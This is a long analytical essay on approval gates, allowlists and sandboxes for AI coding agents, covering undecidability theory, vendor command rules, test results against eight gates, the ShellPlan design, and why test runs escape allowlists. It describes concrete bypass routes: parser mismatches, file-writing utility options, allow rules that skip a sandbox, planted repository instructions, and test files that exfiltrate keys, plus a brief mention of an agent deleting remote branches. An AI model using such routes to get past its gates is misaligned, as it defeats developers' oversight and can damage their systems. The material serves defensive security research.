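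Limits on information flow are usually defined by comparing runs of a program. Suppose a test script reads a file of passwords and then sends a report to a server that the policy allows. The report gives away a password if the script would have sent something different had the password been different, but the monitor observes only the read and the connection in one run. Hamlen and colleagues considered a monitor that simulates both runs in parallel and found that this does not work either. Two runs can behave the same without matching step for step, so the monitor might have to pause for an unlimited time before it could tell whether they differ.

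A designer can respond by enforcing a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as "no network connection after reading the password file". This rule prevents the leak but also stops harmless scripts that read the file and then fetch a library. Hamlen and colleagues handle the secret file by rewriting the program so that any directory listing it requests leaves the file out. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can, so nobody has to decide which kind of program it was. A sandbox that hides credentials from the commands it runs uses the same idea.

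A program can also violate a policy by what it passes to someone else. Amer and colleagues show that if the prohibited event is the delivery of harmful text, the monitor has to classify the text before it is delivered, which is again undecidable. A script that writes a second script into the workspace performs only a permitted write. If the monitor also watches the second script when it runs, it can block the harmful action then. It cannot do so if the second script runs on a colleague's unprotected machine.

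### Gates for agents that call tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the classical theory, which concerned programs, to language-model agents that send email, move money or change files through tools. Ray's gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect and the action the agent proposes, then allows that action, blocks it or substitutes another. The gate must decide before each action because the actions are irreversible.

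According to Ray, such a gate can enforce a policy without ever altering a compliant sequence of actions only if the policy is a safety property, which means that any violation has already happened by some definite point in the sequence. The gate must also be able to compute, for any history, whether the agent has broken the policy yet. When both conditions hold, the gate blocks exactly those actions that would break the policy.

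This leaves out policies that a monitor with more powers could enforce. Ligatti and colleagues had shown that monitors that can suppress actions and insert them later enforce more policies than monitors that can only halt a program. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate cannot, because it must either let the irreversible payment through or block a payment that might have been confirmed.

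The theorem's implications for a shell agent depend on what counts as an action. If the action is the whole command, the gate must know before `python script.py` starts whether the run will write outside the workspace, and the halting reduction shows that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every script. If the action is a single system call, the gate needs only the details of that call. Ray's theorem takes the answers to such questions as given, in the form of what he calls oracle predicates, so the gate's guarantee depends on those answers being correct.

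Ray also studied a gate whose answers come from a fallible judge. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions among simulated office tasks, he reran a small agent 949 times with and without the gate. The attack succeeded in 45 runs without the gate and in 4 with it, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. The models had seven billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial classifiers, but they show that a judge can reduce attacks by blocking most of an agent's calls.

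Undecidability also affects the rules themselves. Ray proves that in a sufficiently expressive policy language, no algorithm can decide whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. He identifies a restricted language in which an algorithm can decide this, and which can still express spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access". People who write approval rules, like people who approve programs, can make analysis possible by restricting the language.

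### All programs, or only the ones on the list

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must judge every program. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies it to AI agents, gives "this agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of an undecidable property, and correctly concludes that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be at once sound, complete and certain to finish. But a gate does not have to judge every program, so it can give up completeness and refuse whatever it cannot decide.

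Hamlen and colleagues describe this as enforcing a conservative approximation. No static analysis can accept exactly the programs that eventually stop, but one can accept the programs that stop within 100 steps and reject the rest. That analysis wrongly rejects a program that stops after 101 steps, but it never accepts one that runs forever.

Let *O* be the programs the gate must allow and *P* the programs that are safe to allow. Pérez-Acle's general condition is that there is a set *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*, and that an algorithm can always decide whether a program is in *A*. It does not matter which other safe programs are in *A*. He proves that such a set exists in a deliberately simple case, two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of these are harmless, and an algorithm can recognise them by their form.

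His practical example is the verifier for eBPF, the part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe programs, and programmers work within its restrictions.

An allowlist of simple tools is a set of this kind. The gate has to decide whether a command string is on the list, which is a question about text. Engineers have to establish once that the listed tools behave as expected with the permitted options, which they can do by reading documentation and source code. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Amer and colleagues give the example of formally verified operating-system kernels, which people have proved correct without a method that works on every program. Li's proof for ShellPlan is possible for the same reason.

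Amer and colleagues note, however, that a rule about the format of programs restores decidability only if it also limits what the programs can do. Banning pipes and redirections makes commands easier to parse, but an allowlist entry for Python still permits every script, as does one for `make`.

### Finite machines and time limits

Real computers have finite memory, so whether a program will make a forbidden write is decidable in a strict sense. Suppose a program has *m* bits of state, counting its memory and its current position in the code, and receives no new input while it runs. It can be in at most 2^*m* configurations. If it runs for 2^*m* steps without a forbidden write, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will loop forever without making one. The approver can therefore run the program for 2^*m* steps and allow it if it makes no forbidden write.

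With 300 bits of memory, or less than 38 bytes, the number of steps is about 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that no method avoids this exponential growth in every case. For any checker that is always right, there is a program of roughly *m* bits on which the checker takes a number of steps proportional to 2^*m*. The checker must also have more memory than the programs it checks, apart from an allowance for its own size.

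A similar result holds when commands have a time limit. If a gate stops every command after ten minutes, anyone can find out whether a script writes outside the workspace in that time by running it for ten minutes. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker cannot be much faster than this on every script. Given a fast checker, he writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. He tested eight checkers against such programs, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was always right. A check that always finishes much sooner must refuse some safe programs or make mistakes.

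### How much the refusals cost

Because of undecidability, any sound gate must refuse some safe programs. Amer and colleagues prove that it must refuse infinitely many, but their proof doesn't show how often a developer will want to run one of them. They also show that, for any fixed pattern of use and any tolerated rate of wrong refusals, some sound gate stays below that rate. It allows a finite list of safe programs that covers nearly all of the use and refuses everything else. The proof shows that such a list exists but gives no general method for finding it, so somebody has to establish that each entry is safe.

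Pérez-Acle measured how often the problem arises by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and compared short test runs with their actual behaviour. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program of any length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The programs were random instructions for a toy machine, so the rates don't carry over to shell scripts. The contrast between random programs and programs written to defeat the checker probably carries over, since a script that waits before doing harm was usually written to wait.

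Undecidability matters most for gates that estimate whether a script is safe. A language model used this way is still an algorithm, and Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, any randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some program. An attacker can look for such programs, though in practice code that confuses the model is enough. Undecidability doesn't help an attacker against a gate that refuses every command it has not proved safe, but such a gate will also refuse some safe commands that the developer wants to run.

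Undecidability alone therefore does not rule out an allowlist of simple tools. It does show that no gate can soundly approve arbitrary project code just by reading it. A gate could include a prover for scripts that are easy to prove safe, such as one that prints the date. But a coding agent constantly writes new scripts, and a test suite loads libraries that nobody has proved anything about. A gate can avoid Rice's theorem by refusing every interpreter and build tool, but it then refuses `npm test` in every project.

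## How far a well-parsed allowlist can be made sound

A gate that refuses every interpreter and build tool still lets an agent list directories, print and search files, and check what has changed in Git. Defenders of allowlists argue that agents mostly use the shell for this kind of work, and that the usual danger is an agent straying outside its project by mistake. They say a careful check of program names and file paths prevents that. The undecidability results do not refute this position, because the gate only has to recognise commands vetted in advance. The open questions are which commands agents actually run and how reliably a gate can recognise the vetted ones.

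### What agents run in a shell

In *Draw the Line* (2026), crisu83 makes the practical case for Acolyte, a coding agent that limits commands without containers or kernel features. Acolyte's first version compared paths as text, so a link inside the workspace could lead outside it. It also passed the whole command string to Bash, which could act on operators that Acolyte had not interpreted, and every command inherited the developer's access keys. The current version starts the named program directly with a list of arguments, so an operator such as `&&` reaches the program as an ordinary argument instead of joining commands. It finds the real location of each argument that looks like a path and refuses any location outside the workspace. It also passes on only a short list of environment variables.

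These checks miss a script that opens an outside file itself. In the post, crisu83 calls this a real limitation but argues that models run `cat`, `grep`, `ls` and build commands rather than writing scripts to steal credentials, and that the gap has caused no real problems so far. The post gives no figures, but others have counted what agents run.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) classifies 138,488 commands that agents used to inspect their environment. `ls` and reading with `cat` made up 65.4% of them, and ten commands accounted for about 98%. An allowlist with ten well-vetted entries could cover nearly all of these commands. The entries can't be bare program names, however, because agents used `cat` to write a file in 44,878 of its 88,208 appearances (50.9%).

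Agents differ most in how they edit. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified the actions in 143,209 recorded runs by 125 combinations of model and surrounding software. In a generic setup built around Bash, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits with short Python scripts inside the command, while Claude Opus 5 made 7.7% that way. The editing method also depends on the surrounding software. Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the editing tool in Claude Code, but only 37.0% with the one in the generic setup. GPT-5.5 used Python scripts for 54.6% of its edits in Codex, even though Codex has its own editing tool. These shares are approximate, because the classifier agreed with a reference panel of six models on the kind of file change 68.8% of the time.

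An allowlist has to refuse inline Python, because an entry for the interpreter permits every script. Most of those scripts presumably replace a few lines in a source file, but the allowlist can't separate them from the rest. So crisu83's description fits Opus 4.7 in Claude Code quite well and GPT-5.5 in Codex rather badly.

In the generic setup, 57.7% of Opus 5's file reads and 76.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's used `sed`, a text-processing program, to print a range of lines. `sed` runs scripts in its own language, which can also write files and start programs, so a gate that allows `sed` has to check the script as well as the command name.

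A workspace boundary also addresses only some of the mistakes agents make. A check on local paths would not have stopped the agent in Anthropic's incident log that deleted remote branches, because the branches were on another machine.

### What vendors claim for their command rules

Claude Code's gate checks much more than command names. It asks the developer about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. When a command's output goes to a file, the gate checks that file against the rules for editing files. It also prompts for some uses of programs in the read-only set, such as `find` when it would delete files or run something, and `ps`, which lists running processes, when its options could print environment variables.

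Anthropic adds to these exceptions over time. According to its documentation, checks on input files, on a program that copies output into files, and on some forms of `ps` were added in three separate releases. Each check presumably closed a gap in an approval system that already parsed commands.

Anthropic's documentation still calls patterns that constrain a command's arguments "fragile". A rule written to match a tool's downloads from one website misses the same download if the command puts an option before the address, uses a different protocol, or stores the address in a variable. A missed match in an allow rule only causes an extra approval prompt, but a deny rule that misses a command fails to block it. For file and network limits that apply regardless of the command's text, Anthropic refers readers to its sandbox.

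Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, makes weaker claims about its rules. Its allowlist matches by prefix, so an entry for `git` covers every Git command. The sample lists in Cursor's *permissions.json reference* include `npm`, `cargo` and `make`, all of which can run project code. The page describes allowlists as "best-effort convenience", and Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all automatic approval settings as guardrails "rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor's *Run Modes* says the allowlist alone suits people who want deterministic behaviour for a small set of trusted, repeated actions. Since May 2026 the recommended default has been Auto-review, which adds a sandbox and a model that reviews whatever the sandbox can't run.

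People who advise developers often recommend an allowlist anyway. The UT Austin slides suggest starting with `ls`, the search tool `rg` and three read-only Git commands, then adding rules one at a time when the developer can say why skipping the prompt is safe. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, prefers an allowlist because an agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they targeted, with an average of 217 commands missing.

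Thakker would enforce several of his ten rules outside the command policy, with network limits in the firewall and credential access in the identity system, so that they still hold if the agent gets around the policy. Neither he nor the two vendors claim that an allowlist is sound. Finding out how close to sound one can get requires comparing the commands that gates approve with what those commands do when they run.

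### Testing eight gates against Bash

Li built ParseGap to make that comparison. It gives each command string to a vendor's unmodified checker and records the verdict. Separately, it runs the same string in GNU Bash 5.2 inside an isolated container, resetting the workspace before each run. Monitors trace every program that starts and compare files in the workspace and in watched locations outside it before and after the run.

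The test strings came from published security advisories, combinations of shell grammar, attack templates, random mutations and the manual pages of ordinary utilities. Li kept only the 4,174 that had a prohibited effect, so that malformed strings that do nothing could not skew a gate's results. The eight agents were Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI, all November 2026 versions.

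The study traced the violations to 17 root causes, of which two were permissive defaults for unattended use and 15 were defects. Most of the defects arose at one of three points where what runs can differ from what was approved: the parsing of the command string, the utility's interpretation of its arguments, and the confinement of the running command.

Seven defects arose because a checker split a string into commands differently from how Bash does. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use the parsing library tree-sitter-bash, and a defect in it made them treat a second command as part of the first, so their deny rules had no effect on the second. On the 405 cases built from shell grammar, Mistral Vibe allowed 1.5% and Roo Code 55.8%, so good parsing evidently helps a great deal. Correct parsing isn't sufficient, though. Qwen Code detected nested commands accurately and returned "ask", but a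 later step let a user's allow rule override that result. Qwen Code allowed 63.6% of the replayed advisory attacks, which Li attributes to this flaw.

Even when the checker and Bash agree on every word of a command, the program can do something the checker did not expect. Many programs that people use only for inspection have arguments that make them write to a file or start a helper program, and an environment variable set at the front of the command can also change their behaviour. Li assembled 55 active cases of this kind, most of them involving only utilities that the read-only policy permits, and every checker allowed some of them.

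| Gate | Prohibited effects allowed, of 55 | Harmless read-only commands escalated, of 161 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |
| Cline | 44 | 0 (with its standard check) |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 12 |

Codex escalated more harmless commands than any other gate and still allowed 39 of the 55 cases. It was strict about shell grammar, which has little bearing on what a permitted utility does with its arguments. Mistral Vibe had hand-written guards for 15 programs and a path check, and still allowed 20 of the cases. Continue, the strictest of the vendors' gates on this test, escalated 384 of the 564 read-only steps when Li replayed recorded agent sessions through it.

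Codex CLI can also run commands in a read-only sandbox that the Linux kernel enforces. When Li ran the 55 cases inside that sandbox, without any allow rules, none of them made a lasting change to a file. The kernel's limits stopped every write that the checkers had missed, without examining the utilities' arguments. The monitors for this control recorded only file changes, so the test doesn't show whether any case started a program that it should not have.

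Adding allow rules removed this protection. When every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex skipped the sandbox, even if the developer had asked for read-only mode. So 39 of the 55 cases passed the checker and then ran unconfined. In live sessions with the same configuration, Li found that no sandbox process started for any of the approved attacks. A developer who added rules for harmless inspection commands, perhaps to reduce prompts, unknowingly turned off the stronger of the two controls. Cursor says that in Auto-review mode allowlisted calls run immediately, while other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible. This suggests that an allowlist entry may affect confinement there too, though Cursor does not say so explicitly on that page.

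To check whether the defects mattered in practice, Li had two models drive the eight agents and request the prohibited commands. Every pairing of agent and model produced at least one prohibited effect, and 14 of the 16 did so despite rules meant to prevent it. Because the prompts asked for the commands directly, the trials show that the gates fail but not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test where the instructions came from a file in the repository, Roo Code produced the effect in all five trials with one model and in one of five with the other.

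### Compiling a command once

These failures are evidence against the gates that vendors ship, but they don't show that every allowlist must fail. Li designed ShellPlan to remove the causes one by one. Suppose an agent proposes `grep -n TODO notes.txt | head`, which searches a file and prints the first few matches.

1. **Compile the string.** ShellPlan translates it into a plan, a data structure that lists each program, its arguments and any redirections, and records how the programs connect. Here the plan has two programs joined by a pipe. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash, and escalates a string that uses anything else.
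2. **Check the programs.** The policy must permit each program, and the program's file must lie outside the workspace, where a project could have planted an imitation. Interpreters and programs that exist to run other programs escalate as a class.
3. **Check the arguments.** Each of about twenty utilities has a positive specification, a list of the options it may receive and the number of files it may name. Anything missing from the list escalates. The specification for `sort`, for example, leaves out the options that name an output file or a helper program.
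4. **Check Git's configuration.** Before any Git command, ShellPlan lists the settings of the repository and of every repository nested inside it. It proceeds only if each setting is on a list of harmless ones, which excludes hooks and external helpers.
5. **Launch the programs.** ShellPlan fills in variables and file-name wildcards, checks the resulting arguments again, and asks the kernel to start `grep` and `head` directly. No shell receives the text, and ShellPlan leaves any operating-system sandbox as it was.

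Acolyte also starts programs directly, but it trims the environment they inherit, while ShellPlan preserves it to match Bash's behaviour. The third step, which uses argument specifications, is the main addition. Li found that an earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. Acolyte's path checks would presumably stop some of those 32, but they can't catch a helper program or a write inside the workspace.

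Positive specifications also fail more safely than guards against known dangers. If a new release of a utility adds an option that writes files, an existing guard allows it, whereas a positive specification escalates it until someone reviews it.

### Two theorems and two assumptions

Li proves two theorems about this design. The first is that if ShellPlan refuses a string, it starts none of the string's commands, opens none of the files named in its redirections, and runs at most a few fixed, read-only probes of its own. If it approves the string, every process it starts directly is either a command from the approved plan or one of those probes. This rules out the parsing failures, since there is no second reading of the string that could differ from the first.

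The second theorem limits what the approved programs can do. It applies when every program in the plan has a specification, which excludes test runners and anything else that executes project code. Every resulting process is then a command from the plan, a probe, or a helper specified by trusted configuration. The only files that change are the plan's redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and Git's index. A read-only policy permits output redirection only to `/dev/null`, the system's discard file, so the only lasting file change is a refreshed index.

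The second theorem needs both of these assumptions:

- **A1, the trusted base.** Li's threat model holds: the adversary controls the workspace and the text that the agent reads, but not the inherited environment, outside configuration or installed programs.
- **A2, the utilities behave as specified.** A utility that receives only permitted arguments writes no files beyond the exceptions above and starts no programs except under trusted configuration. It also interprets its options the way the specification does.

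The proof relies most on A2, an unproved assumption about how twenty real programs behave. Li tested parts of it. All 1,213 options checked across the specified utilities matched the specification on whether they take the next word as their value, though an earlier round had found nine that did not. Li also ran nine Git subcommands with each of 85 permitted settings, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These tests cover only particular versions of the utilities, and an update that changed what a permitted option does would break A2 even if ShellPlan stayed the same.

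The guarantee also covers only Li's effect policy, which has no rule about reading. The read-only list includes `printenv`, which prints environment variables, and these often hold access keys. The list is sound for a policy against damage, but protecting secrets would require removing `printenv` and restricting which files `cat` and `grep` may open. Anthropic's exception for `ps` addresses the same risk. A specification could include such limits, though `cat` would then need a check on what each path resolves to, as in Acolyte.

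### Attacks blocked and work refused

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases and escalated 12 of the 161 harmless commands in the table above. Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI, which escalated the most, each still allowed two commands that did more than read. On this collection, ShellPlan was safer than the strictest vendors' gates and escalated fewer harmless commands.

Real agent sessions, replayed under a test plan that Li fixed in advance, were harder. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%) on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than Codex CLI's 73.0%, but none of the 108 from OpenHands. Of the 221 refusals across both sets, 198 occurred because ShellPlan does not support `cd`, which changes the working directory, or because its policy omits `nl`, which prints a file with line numbers.

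Li regards support for `nl` and `cd` as clear extensions. That seems right for `nl`, which needs one more specification. Supporting `cd` is a bigger change, because the directory determines which files every later argument refers to and which repository Git reads. Claude Code accepts `cd` as read-only but prompts for some combinations of `cd` with Git or a redirection. Extending the work to `cd` is probably feasible, but the present theorems don't establish that it would be secure.

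The share of read-only steps also makes an allowlist look like a more complete solution than it is. Under the read-only policy, ShellPlan admitted 348 of the 1,457 shell commands in those sessions, a little under a quarter. The rest included edits, scripts and test runs, which a developer would have to approve in some other way.

Li also measured whether agents could finish their work when no person was available to approve anything. The six frontier models completed all 36 standard tasks behind ShellPlan, and 20 of 24 runs on tasks that deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan does not support. They could do so because an agent can easily rewrite a refused command. Across all ten models, ShellPlan escalated something in 54 harmless runs, and the agents completed 36 of them, mostly by rephrasing the command.

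The four smaller models did worse, finishing 18 of 40 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 33 of 40 without a gate. Across all ten models, the total fell from 93 of 100 without a gate to 74 with ShellPlan. In the same benchmark's attack tasks, none of 90 attempts succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a gate and 6 with a language model as reviewer. The models completed more harmless tasks with the reviewer than with ShellPlan, 87 of 100, but the reviewer added about six seconds per task, while ShellPlan added about a thousandth of a second.

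These results support the view that frontier models can work within a strict allowlist, but only for inspection, which was the easier half of the claim about ordinary development work. Every gate received the same grant of 15 inspection commands, and escalated commands failed, so none of the 36 standard tasks can have depended on running a build or a test suite through the shell.

### Defects found in the gate itself

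The theorems describe ShellPlan's design, and the audits show how hard it was to make the program and its specifications match. Li reviewed three successive versions line by line and fuzzed them with large numbers of generated inputs. The first round found 15 root causes, eight of them security defects. The second round tested a version that already had the first round's fixes and found 18, six of them security defects. These included ways to escape the workspace through links and Git's internal pointers.

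The third version did better. Of 43 new security probes, 21 would have had a prohibited effect under Bash, and ShellPlan admitted none of those under its read-only policies. In the mode that permits writing to the workspace, however, it failed to recognise one disguised form of the directories that hold Git's records, which it is meant to protect, so commands could change Git's settings there. In a follow-up with 52 commands, ShellPlan's other checks kept those settings from running anything, while Bash ran planted code in 20 cases. Like the parsing failures, this defect arose because two programs interpreted the same thing differently, but here it was a directory instead of a string.

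Because ShellPlan runs the plan itself, it must also reproduce Bash's behaviour. Its results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. It admitted 434 of 1,523 varied shell commands in another collection and returned a wrong result for one of them, without any unsafe effect. This contradicted Li's advance prediction that there would be no mismatches.

Li designed the gate, the attack suites and the audits, and reported them in a preprint. Outside attackers might look in other places, and the number of defects found in the first two rounds gives some reason to expect that they would find more. But outsiders could properly audit a gate that covers only twenty utilities, which they could hardly do for one that tries to anticipate every program on the machine.

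In the live test inside Codex CLI, ShellPlan refused all five attacks on the read-only policy, each of which had succeeded against the standard Codex configuration. The gate made those refusals without help from the operating system, but the setup around it did rely on the operating system. Li turned off Codex's own shell tool, kept its read-only sandbox to block file edits by other routes, and ran each command under an unprivileged account with a cleaned environment. Such an account can change few files even if the gate makes a mistake, and cleaning the environment helps to make A1 true. A developer who runs the same gate under a normal account, in a terminal configured by a project's setup script, has neither protection.

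The live test also exposed a problem that no command gate can prevent. When Codex opened an untrusted repository, its startup routine called Git, and a setting in the repository made Git run a program outside the sandbox. This happened before the model had proposed any command, so a gate had nothing to approve or refuse.

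## Tests and builds as the hard case for allowlists

ShellPlan's containment proof covers programs that inspect a project. An agent that fixes bugs must also change files and check that the change works, usually by running the project's tests. Permission to edit project files and permission to run the tests each seem modest, but together they let the agent run any program with the developer's rights, however exactly the gate parses the test command.

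### Editing plus testing

The argument has four steps:

1. The agent may edit files in the workspace.
2. The agent may run the test command without asking.
3. The test command executes files in the workspace.
4. The agent can therefore write any program into one of those files and run it with the test command.

A test runner exists to execute project files, so designers can't remove the third step. Code in languages such as Python and JavaScript can open files, connect to other machines and start programs, so a test can do almost anything the developer's account can.

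Let *t* be the test command and *q* any program the developer could run. The agent can use permitted edits to put the project in a state σ where Eff(*t*, σ) includes the effects of *q*. If the policy prohibits any of those effects, a gate that always allows *t* is unsound. The two Makefiles led to the same conclusion, but the harmful file was already in the project in that example, whereas here the agent can create it with permissions it already has.

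Suppose a developer reads a short test file, approves running it with the Python test runner (`pytest tests/test_dates.py`), and chooses not to be asked again. The agent then edits the file several times.

| What the test file contains | Gate's answer | What the command does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests the developer read, which compare dates | Allow | Runs the tests and writes some cache files |
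| A new test that cleans up a temporary directory but gets the path wrong | Allow | Deletes a directory the developer needs |
| A test the agent wrote after reading planted instructions | Allow | Reads an access key and sends it to an attacker |

The command string and its parse are the same in all three rows. The second row involves only a kind of bug that human programmers also write, with no attacker.

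More precise rules don't help. The open-source agent OpenCode parses every command with a full grammar. When a developer chooses "always allow", it uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many words of the command the permission should cover. *Harness Engineering* (2026) explains that permission for an `npm run` command covers three words, so allowing one script does not allow the others. But the permission still applies after the script itself changes. OpenCode also checks whether the paths in file-handling commands lead outside the project, but this check misses paths inside a test file because they never appear in the command.

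A gate that forbids edits to test files would still let the agent change what an approved test command runs, because tests execute the source files the agent is there to edit. It would also block common work, since 23% of coding agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026).

### NVIDIA's case for control below the command

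In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team argued for operating-system controls because coding agents execute arbitrary code "by design". Test-driven development requires an agent to write code and run it to observe the results, and agents increasingly write throwaway scripts as well. Once control passes to a subprocess, the approval gate can neither observe nor stop it. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Operating-system controls apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

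NVIDIA's statement that application-level controls are insufficient is right about tests and builds, but too broad for a short list of inspection tools. ShellPlan cannot observe `grep` or `pytest` after launching them, but its designer could establish beforehand what `grep` does with the permitted options. Nobody can do that for `pytest`, because its behaviour depends on files that the agent may have just changed.

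The team also wants the system to block every change an agent makes to its own configuration files, even inside the workspace and even if the user would approve it. These files can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events. An agent that can edit them can therefore use a hook to run code without needing permission to run tests.

### What the strictest gate does with pytest

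Li's ShellPlan refuses all interpreters, such as Python, but a developer can allow pytest, which executes Python files, by adding it to the policy. Li leaves npm, pytest and `make` outside the containment theorem, and ShellPlan marks a plan that uses such a program as outside its specifications. The theorem that no shell rereads the command still holds, so ShellPlan starts exactly the test command that it approved, but it guarantees nothing about what the tests then do.

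Li measured the effect of this exclusion on the recorded SWE-bench sessions by adding pytest and the comparison tool `diff` to the read-only policy. ShellPlan then admitted 398 commands. Leaving aside refreshes of Git's index, 44 of them had effects that the policy did not permit, and all 44 were pytest runs. The 348 commands that used only specified utilities had no such effects.

These were ordinary test runs on benchmark tasks, so 44 is not a count of harmful events. The policy prohibited every lasting file change and every unlisted program, and test runs commonly leave cache files behind. The figure shows that a policy strict enough for inspection does not fit testing, and that ShellPlan's precision matters little once a developer allows pytest. Under the same policy, Codex CLI's checker allowed 46 commands with unpermitted effects out of 390, and Gemini CLI's allowed 48 out of 400. Continue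 allowed only seven, but it allowed just 185 commands in total.

### After the first test run

Li proves containment for one approved command at a time and does not discuss how a test run affects later commands. The consequence described here is an inference from assumption A1, that the configuration and programs outside the workspace are trustworthy.

A test suite that runs without confinement has the developer's permissions, so it can change many of the things that A1 assumes can be trusted. NVIDIA's examples include start-up scripts that run in each new terminal, the user's Git settings, and programs in a directory the user owns. Suppose a test changes one of the user's Git settings so that Git will start a helper program. Later, the agent proposes a Git command from the allowlist. ShellPlan parses it correctly, checks the repository's settings and launches Git, which starts the helper.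 ShellPlan has followed its rules, but the theorem no longer applies because A1 is false.

The guarantee then fails for every later command, even in later sessions, until somebody restores the files. The gate cannot detect this because it checks only the repository's Git settings and accepts the user's as they are. Pinning the user's files as well would not help, since an unconfined test could alter the recorded digests.

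Ordinary test suites leave these files alone, so A1 probably stays true in most sessions. Replacing `ls` or `grep` usually takes administrator rights, although a directory the developer owns may come earlier in the search path. But the developer now has to assume the tests behaved well, and the proof was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. Running each command under an unprivileged account, as Li did inside Codex CLI, would keep A1 largely true through a test run, but that protection comes from the kernel.

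### How often agents run code

A developer could approve each run of project code by hand if agents rarely ran it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) is the best evidence from real work of how often they do, with almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. The agents made 1,996,558 tool calls, of which 117,014 (5.9%) were shell commands that started with a build tool, package manager or interpreter. That is about one in eight shell commands and an average of six or seven per session.

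The true number is probably higher. The categories appear to depend on a command's first word, so a command that changes directory and then runs the tests would count as a file operation. Every command in Li's OpenHands sessions began by changing directory. Some calls in the build category, such as checking a compiler's version, run no project code, but they probably don't offset this undercount. The sample consists of early adopters with public repositories, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

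The order of commands matters for the session argument. Baumann and colleagues found that agents usually start a turn by reading and searching, make more edits and run more build commands later, and most often end with Git commands. An agent that tests its work before committing it therefore runs Git after the tests, when ShellPlan's guarantee for Git may no longer hold.

Benchmark agents run code more often. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) analysed 7,745 public recordings from SWE-bench and found code execution in every combination of agent and model. Claude Opus 4.5 ran code an average of 15.9 times per task in the LiveSWEAgent agent. These tasks ask for a bug fix that passes tests, so agents probably run code more often on them than when a developer asks for an explanation.

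Agents also run a lot of code that never becomes part of the project. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, analysed 29,260 recorded sessions from his own work between February and October 2026. Of the 1,364,208 lines of code the agents wrote, 351,518 (25.8%) were in programs that they ran once and never saved. One researcher's prototypes may not represent industrial software, but the share is consistent with NVIDIA's remark about throwaway scripts and with Badertdinov and Golubev's finding that some models make most of their edits with inline Python.

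Many developers have already removed the prompts that would stop such commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The figure doesn't show how many of those clicks were for test commands.

### Code the developer would run anyway

One reply is that the developer will run the same tests on the same machine, probably without a sandbox. Developers routinely run their colleagues' code, as well as library code they have never read. On this view, an agent's test run adds no new kind of risk, and requiring approval for it holds the agent to a stricter standard than developers apply to themselves.

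This is a good argument when the developer will run the code anyway. If an agent writes a harmful test and the developer runs it an hour later, isolating the agent's run only delays the harm. That may happen often, because in 41% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and some of those developers presumably read little of it.

That reply doesn't cover every case, though. Developers never run the one-off programs that Monperrus counted, and Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into commits. The rest may have run on the developer's machine even though the developer never chose to keep it. An agent also runs its code seconds after writing it, before anyone has had a chance to read it. And a colleague is accountable for the code they contribute, whereas an agent that has followed planted instructions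 may be running an attacker's code.

The reply therefore justifies running tests unconfined when the developer has already been running them and the agent has made no edits since. It shows that some risk is tolerable, but it does not make the gate sound.

### Reading the changes first

A developer could instead review every change before the tests run, with each approval valid only for the files as reviewed. The protection then depends on how well the developer reads the code. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a developer used to approving nearly everything could easily miss a harmful line in a long set of changes.

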